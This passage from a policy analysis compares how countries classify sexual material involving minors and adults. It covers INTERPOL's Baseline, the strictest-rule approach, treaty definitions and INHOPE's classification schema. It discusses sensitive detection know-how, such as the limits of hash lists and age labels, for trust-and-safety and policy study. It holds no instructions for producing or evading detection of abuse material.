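| Drawings | 10 of 54 (19%) | 6 of 41 (15%) |
| Adults who appear to be minors | 23 of 50 (46%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |
| Fictional text | 22 of 46 (48%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |

In the middle column, "prohibited" causes the least conflict in every row. Leaving out the conditional answers makes "permitted" the best verdict for the last two rows. The better choice for these two kinds of material therefore depends on how one counts countries such as France, which prohibits both only in some circumstances.

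The figures give Malta the same weight as the United States, so a company that weighted countries by number of users would get different results. The figures also include the survey's mistakes. The United States is one of the four countries listed as permitting realistic images, although federal law prohibits many of them. Counting it among the countries that prohibit them would lower the conflict to 3 of 59.

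The only row without conflict is of little use to an image classifier because it concerns minors who look like adults, and the classifier can't tell from the picture that the prohibition applies.

A taxonomy also has to get all its categories right. Forty-two countries have a definite answer for all five kinds of material, and they fall into eight groups if we ignore the conditions.

| Verdicts | Countries |
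|---|---|
| All five prohibited | 16, including France, Germany and South Korea |
| All but fictional text prohibited | Austria, Bulgaria, Netherlands, Spain, Thailand |
| All but adults who appear to be minors prohibited | Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, Nigeria, Portugal, Taiwan |
| Fictional text and adults who appear to be minors permitted | Greece, Poland, Russia, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Only realistic images and minors who appear to be adults prohibited | Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Moldova |
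| Only minors who appear to be adults prohibited | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Japan, Slovakia, United States |
| Drawings and adults who appear to be minors permitted | Italy |
| Drawings and fictional text permitted | Romania |

The best single set of verdicts therefore matches 16 of 42 countries. Eight sets would match all of them, though accounting for the conditions would require more sets. Countries with the same verdicts are sometimes in different regions, as with Thailand and Austria, or Taiwan and Ireland.

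### INTERPOL's Baseline

A single taxonomy could avoid conflict by covering only material that every country prohibits. INTERPOL's *Blocking and categorizing content* describes such a category, called Baseline. An image or video qualifies if it shows serious sexual abuse of a real child who appears prepubescent and three independent reviewers have validated it. INTERPOL considers this material illegal in all 196 of its member countries. It keeps a list of the files' digital signatures, and network operators who find a match alert the police and remove the file.

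The criteria exclude most of the images that annotators find difficult. In the 2017 study of British police staff, the coders mainly disagreed about older children. The criteria also avoid the legal disagreement over drawings because they require a real child.

Requiring three reviewers to accept each image makes wrong entries rare, but it can also keep many qualified images off the list. If each reviewer independently accepts 5% of the images that do not meet the criteria and 90% of those that do, all three will accept about 0.01% of the unqualified images and 73% of the qualified ones.

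This calculation assumes that reviewers judge independently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Rottier (2025) had two Dutch police raters classify 2,031 potentially illegal items. They agreed on 89.4% when they voted blind and on 97.1% when they could see earlier votes. The earlier votes may have corrected some mistakes, or the raters may have followed each other, so the higher figure is not evidence of greater accuracy. Reviewing everything three times also exposes more people to distressing material. Rottier suggests fewer checks for clear Baseline images and more for ambiguous ones.

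Even this narrow definition has more than one version. INHOPE's *What is Baseline?* (2021) includes images of a real child who appears younger than 13 if there is "a clear focus on the child's genital or anal area". Read literally, that could include a doctor's photograph, which most countries permit. INTERPOL's wording excludes the photograph because it requires serious abuse. Kuo and Raidma report that in Portugal a medical image would count as Baseline if it was taken without consent or had no academic purpose.

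Baseline does not cover older teenagers, invented children, text, sound, grooming or any material about adults. None of the five example items qualifies. A company can safely treat a match as prohibited everywhere, but the absence of a match does not show that an item is legal. If a developer trained a classifier with Baseline images as "prohibited" and everything else as "permitted", the classifier would learn to label abuse images of 15-year-olds as permitted.

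### The strictest rule everywhere

A company could also prohibit in all its markets whatever any one of them prohibits. This is legally attractive because hosting unlawful material can be an offence, while blocking lawful material usually is not. Blocking lawful material is still undesirable, however, and can have legal consequences. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to give reasons for removals and to consider users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms.

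The strictest rule, prohibiting all five kinds of material, would block something lawful in 26 of the 42 countries but would not let through anything that the survey lists as illegal. A company that prohibited only sexual images of minors who look like adults would match the law in four countries and allow unlawful material in the other 38.

Applying a stricter country's law works for blocking but less well for reports to the police. In Slovenia, children who make sexual images of themselves are not punished, even if they distribute them. A service that blocked such an image would at least stop it from spreading. If it also reported the child as an offender under another country's stricter law, the report could start an investigation into conduct that Slovenia does not punish.

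Child protection is a good reason for a uniform rule on sexual images of real minors. A wrongly permitted image can circulate for decades, while wrongly blocking one usually does much less harm. Uniform laws also help investigators. *AHC 6th session Explanatory notes on DTC*, from the United Nations crime office (UNODC), defends a common age limit of 18 because of dual criminality, the principle that one country may help another investigate only if both treat the conduct as a crime. If one country's limit is 16 and another's is 18, an image of a 17-year-old may fall outside their cooperation. But a company's rules cannot solve that problem, because dual criminality depends on statutes.

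Even for images of minors, the strictest rule can be a poor choice. Three countries prohibit medical images of minors. Applying their rule everywhere would contradict the law of 42 others, whereas permitting the images everywhere would contradict the law of only those three. The stricter rule would also harm doctors who send each other clinical photographs and parents who send them to doctors.

The objections are much stronger for adult content. The strictest rule would combine Indonesia's ban on explicit videos with Russia's ban on presenting gay and straight couples as socially equal. Under that rule, German adults would lose access to lawful pornography, and a health service in Berlin could not publish a leaflet that treated both kinds of couple alike.

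Supporters of a uniform rule could reply that a company need not follow laws that violate human rights, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled against an earlier version of the Russian law. This is a reasonable limit, but the company would then have to choose which countries' laws to count instead of simply following the strictest rule. Supporters could also propose an exception for health and education, but this would help only if it were part of the definition. Azure's sexual category, for instance, covers anatomy and romantic relationships, so the leaflet would still fall under it.

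A third reply is that users can go to a less restrictive service, but that becomes harder when companies share their decisions. Through Lantern, a programme of the industry group Tech Coalition, companies exchange usernames, web addresses and hashes linked to child exploitation. INHOPE (2025) reports that Lantern processed 296,336 such signals in 2024 and that companies acted against 102,082 accounts.

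BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that unclear definitions could widen the programme's scope. In its example, an American company bans content about transgender health in the name of child safety and shares signals about it, leading other platforms to act too. BSR considered CSAM relatively easy to define but grooming harder, partly because people in some jurisdictions accuse LGBT users who discuss sexual orientation of grooming children. The assessment describes a risk and does not show that companies have shared such signals. Lantern's rules limit sharing to signals about child sexual exploitation and abuse, but an unclear definition of grooming would make that limit unclear too.

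A uniform strict rule is easiest to defend for realistic sexual images of minors, provided that it exempts medical use, because few laws conflict with it and few people need the material it blocks. For adult content, such a rule would stop people in every country from reading whatever the most restrictive government bans.

### What treaties harmonise

Governments can reduce the conflict by changing their laws, and three treaties define child sexual abuse material. The Council of Europe produced the Budapest Convention on cybercrime in 2001 and the Lanzarote Convention, specifically to protect children, six years later (Council of Europe, 2007). The United Nations adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024, and the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces the text.

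| | Budapest Convention | Lanzarote Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit | 18, but a state may choose 16 or 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Invented minors | Realistic images, unless a state opts out | A state may exempt making and possession | A state may limit the offence to existing people |
| Adults who appear to be minors | Included, unless a state opts out | Not expressly included | Not expressly included |
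| Text and sound | Not required | Not required | Optional |
| Images that teenagers make of themselves | No specific exemption | A state may exempt private, consensual images above the age of consent | A state may exempt children's own conduct and some private, consensual images |

The treaties agree most where national laws do, on visual material showing real children, and largely leave the disputed categories to each state. Article 14 of the UN convention lets a state limit the offence to material that represents existing people or to visual material. It also lets a state exempt children who make images of themselves, or consensual images of lawful conduct that the participants keep private. Even if a state could use at most one option from each pair, nine different definitions would comply with the treaty.

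Treaties also refer back to national law. The UN convention's grooming offence covers online contact meant to lead to a sexual offence against a child, but each state's law defines the sexual offence, so differences in the age of consent remain. States may also require some further act, which allows a narrow grooming offence like the one in the EU's 2011 directive.

For adults, Article 16 requires states to prohibit sharing intimate images without consent. It defines an intimate image as a "visual recording" that was private at the time of recording. A stolen photograph fits this definition well, but a generated nude does not clearly fit, because no private moment was recorded. The article also does not cover making an image and keeping it.

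Some campaigners object to the options. C-Fam's *New UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens Door to Pedophilia and Legalizes Child Sexting* argues that Article 14 lets countries decriminalise some depictions of abuse. FAFCE (2024), a federation of Catholic family associations, argues that it leaves room for AI-generated material. They are right that a state can leave out images of wholly invented children. But the treaty does not itself legalise anything, and it preserves international obligations that protect children better. EU countries, for example, must still prohibit "realistic images" under the 2011 directive. The options probably also helped countries with different laws agree on a text.

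A state can use a reservation to decline to apply part of a treaty, which makes it harder to infer national law from a list of members. Andorra, for example, used one to limit the rules on attempted offences in the Council of Europe's Lanzarote Convention, according to the declarations made under the convention. To find out whether a drawing was illegal in a member state, a developer would need to read the state's reservations and its criminal code.

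### Shared labels with national rules

Countries can share a vocabulary without agreeing on verdicts. Analysts record an item's attributes, and a separate rule for each country turns them into a verdict, much as PolicyShiftBench computes its labels. The verdict in country *c* is *R*(*c*, *A*(*x*), *d*), where *A*(*x*) is item *x*'s list of attributes and *d* is what someone did with the item, such as making, keeping or sharing it.

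The method works only if the attributes distinguish every pair of items that some country treats differently. Coarse labels fail this test. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) describes four Tech Coalition labels that companies can use when they report CSAM to the American hotline. Each label combines "A" (a prepubescent child) or "B" (a post-pubescent one) with "1" (a sex act) or "2" (a "lascivious exhibition"). An image of a sex act is B1 whether it shows a 17-year-old or a physically mature 13-year-old, although German law has a separate and more serious offence involving children under 14.

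The IWF, the British hotline, records more about each image. According to its *IntelliGrade FAQs*, analysts assign an age band (0–2, 3–6, 7–10, 11–13, 14–15 or 16–17), describe the activity shown and note whether the image appears to be self-generated. The IWF can then extract hash lists that fit the law of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, as well as a list for Baseline.

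IntelliGrade shows that labels can serve several legal systems, though five English-speaking countries with related legal traditions are not a hard test. Its age bands divide at 14, which could also help to separate Germany's two offences, but not at 13, the limit in INHOPE's version of Baseline, so the IWF needs more than the age band to produce that list. Filtering can only select from what the IWF has already collected, so a list for a stricter country would lack any drawing that the IWF did not collect because British law permits it.

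INHOPE's Universal Classification Schema is meant to work for any country. It grew out of work by Taskforce Argos, an Australian police unit, between 2017 and 2019. INHOPE's *Global Standard Project* explains that police, hotlines, charities and technology companies spent nine months combining earlier systems, including IntelliGrade and the American industry's labels. INHOPE launched the result in March 2023, aiming to make labels assigned in one country usable in another and to provide annotated data for training CSAM detectors. INHOPE's *Launching Version 3 of the Universal Classification Schema*, from June 2025, promises clearer definitions and more fields for additional information.

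### The five items under two countries' rules

INHOPE gives the schema only to approved users, so the attributes in the next table are illustrative.

| Item | Person shown | Form | Content and purpose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a 19-year-old | Real, documented age 19, looks under 18 | Photograph | Explicit, sexual | To making and sharing |
| Drawing | Invented, looks under 18 | Stylised drawing | Explicit, sexual | Does not apply |
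| Leaflet for 15-year-olds | Nobody | Text and diagrams | Health education | Does not apply |
| Generated nude | Real, identifiable adult | Photorealistic, generated | Nudity, purpose unknown | None |
| Classical painting | Adult | Painting | Nudity, art | Does not apply |

Suppose someone keeps a copy of each item that another person made. English and South Korean rules then give these verdicts.

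| Item | England | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a 19-year-old | Permitted | Prohibited, if the person counts as appearing to be a minor |
| Drawing | Prohibited, if pornographic, grossly offensive and sufficiently sexual | Prohibited |
| Leaflet for 15-year-olds | Permitted | Permitted |
| Generated nude | No general offence | Prohibited |
| Classical painting | Permitted | Permitted |

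The two countries can use the same description of the photograph because it records both the documented age, which the English rule depends on, and the apparent age, which the South Korean rule depends on. If the dataset had only the label "adult" or "minor", the label would be wrong for one of the countries.

If the person posts the generated nude online, the verdict under English law changes to "prohibited" although every attribute of the image stays the same. The service has to identify both the image and what the person did with it, which is easy for a public post and harder for a file in private storage.

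English law leaves it to courts to judge whether an image is "grossly offensive", so a sensible English rule would send the drawing to a human reviewer rather than classify it automatically. The schema covers only child sexual exploitation and abuse, so a company would need additional attributes for the generated nude and the painting, much like those that PolicyShiftBench uses for nudity.

### Facts that labels cannot supply

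Analysts still have to estimate the age they enter in an age field. In the 2021 study of British police analysts, the highest and lowest estimates for an image typically differed by four to five years, a range wider than most of the IWF's age bands and twice as wide as either of the two oldest. Better guidance may help with younger children. INHOPE reports that Google worked with Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health to review its guidelines on pubertal status and planned to share them with partners by the end of 2025. But analysts cannot use such guidelines to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old if both are physically mature.

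A good schema can at least record that the age is unknown. Each country can then apply its own rule for doubtful cases. The Polish and French hotlines, for example, have different rules. If analysts have to guess the age, they replace the national rules with their own.

A consent label also requires outside evidence, and a person may withdraw consent after copies of the label have spread to other databases. The label would need a date and a way to send corrections to everyone who received it.

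Intent is even harder to classify, because an analyst can record where a photograph appeared but usually has to infer why someone kept it. According to Kuo and Raidma, Italian law does not treat sexualised modelling by minors as a serious crime if the images are made and used solely for commercial or promotional purposes. But the same photograph could come from a clothing catalogue or from someone who collected catalogue pictures for sexual reasons.

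Errors in attributes also add up. If a country's rule depends on five attributes and analysts get each one right 95% of the time, independently, they will get all five right for only 77% of items. Some of those errors will not change the verdict, but others will change it in several countries at once.

### Adoption so far

INHOPE has moved more slowly than it planned. In March 2024, INHOPE's *The future of the Universal Classification Schema* presented a plan to add the labels to ICCAM, the platform hotlines use to exchange reports, by the middle of that year. INHOPE also wanted a dataset with every possible combination of labels by the end of 2024, so that each hotline could judge the items under its own law. Software would then use these judgements to show an item's legality in every INHOPE country.

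The dataset was an ambitious goal because twenty yes-or-no labels allow more than a million combinations, though many of these could never occur. Safe Online's *A universal language for CSAM classification* nevertheless describes automatic assessment as already possible and says that the schema "can map to any legislative criteria" on CSAM worldwide.

INHOPE (2026) announced in April that the new version of ICCAM supports the labels, almost two years after the original target. The labels are "available but not mandatory", and hotlines can also set up presets based on their national systems. INHOPE's list of improvements does not include automatic legal verdicts.

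By late 2025, the schema had received 500 access requests, more than 30 organisations were using it, and INHOPE had trained 65 people to apply it. These numbers are respectable for a specialised tool, but they do not measure how many images carry the labels. INHOPE's *Annual report 2025 opening from the executive director* makes faster adoption a priority for 2026, which suggests INHOPE was not satisfied with the pace.

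The schema's conditions of use both help and hinder a common standard. INHOPE's *Terms of Use Universal Classification Schema* makes the schema free for approved organisations, including technology companies and research institutions. Users may adopt only part of it, but they must keep it confidential and may not create or test amended versions, because incompatible variants would defeat its purpose. A country that needed an extra attribute would therefore have to ask INHOPE to add it, and outsiders cannot check whether the labels fit their own law. INHOPE does not warrant that the schema complies with any legal requirement, so each user remains responsible for complying with its national rules.

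INHOPE's announcements report how many people use the schema, but not how consistently they apply it. INHOPE's executive director attributed faster removal of CSAM in countries with a hotline, 1.4 days on average compared with 40 days elsewhere, to coordination and shared standards. But that comparison concerns hotlines in general, and countries that have one may also have better-funded police and more cooperative hosting companies, so the figures cannot show what the schema contributes.

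A useful evaluation would have analysts from several countries label the same items independently. Lawyers from those countries would separately judge whether each item was legal, and the researchers would compare their judgements with the verdicts that the national rules produced from the labels. If the analysts chose different labels, the definitions would need revising. If they chose the same labels but a verdict was still wrong, either that country's rule would be wrong or the schema would lack a necessary attribute. Only organisations that may lawfully hold the material could run the full test, but others could start with the medical images, drawings and texts that are legal where they work.
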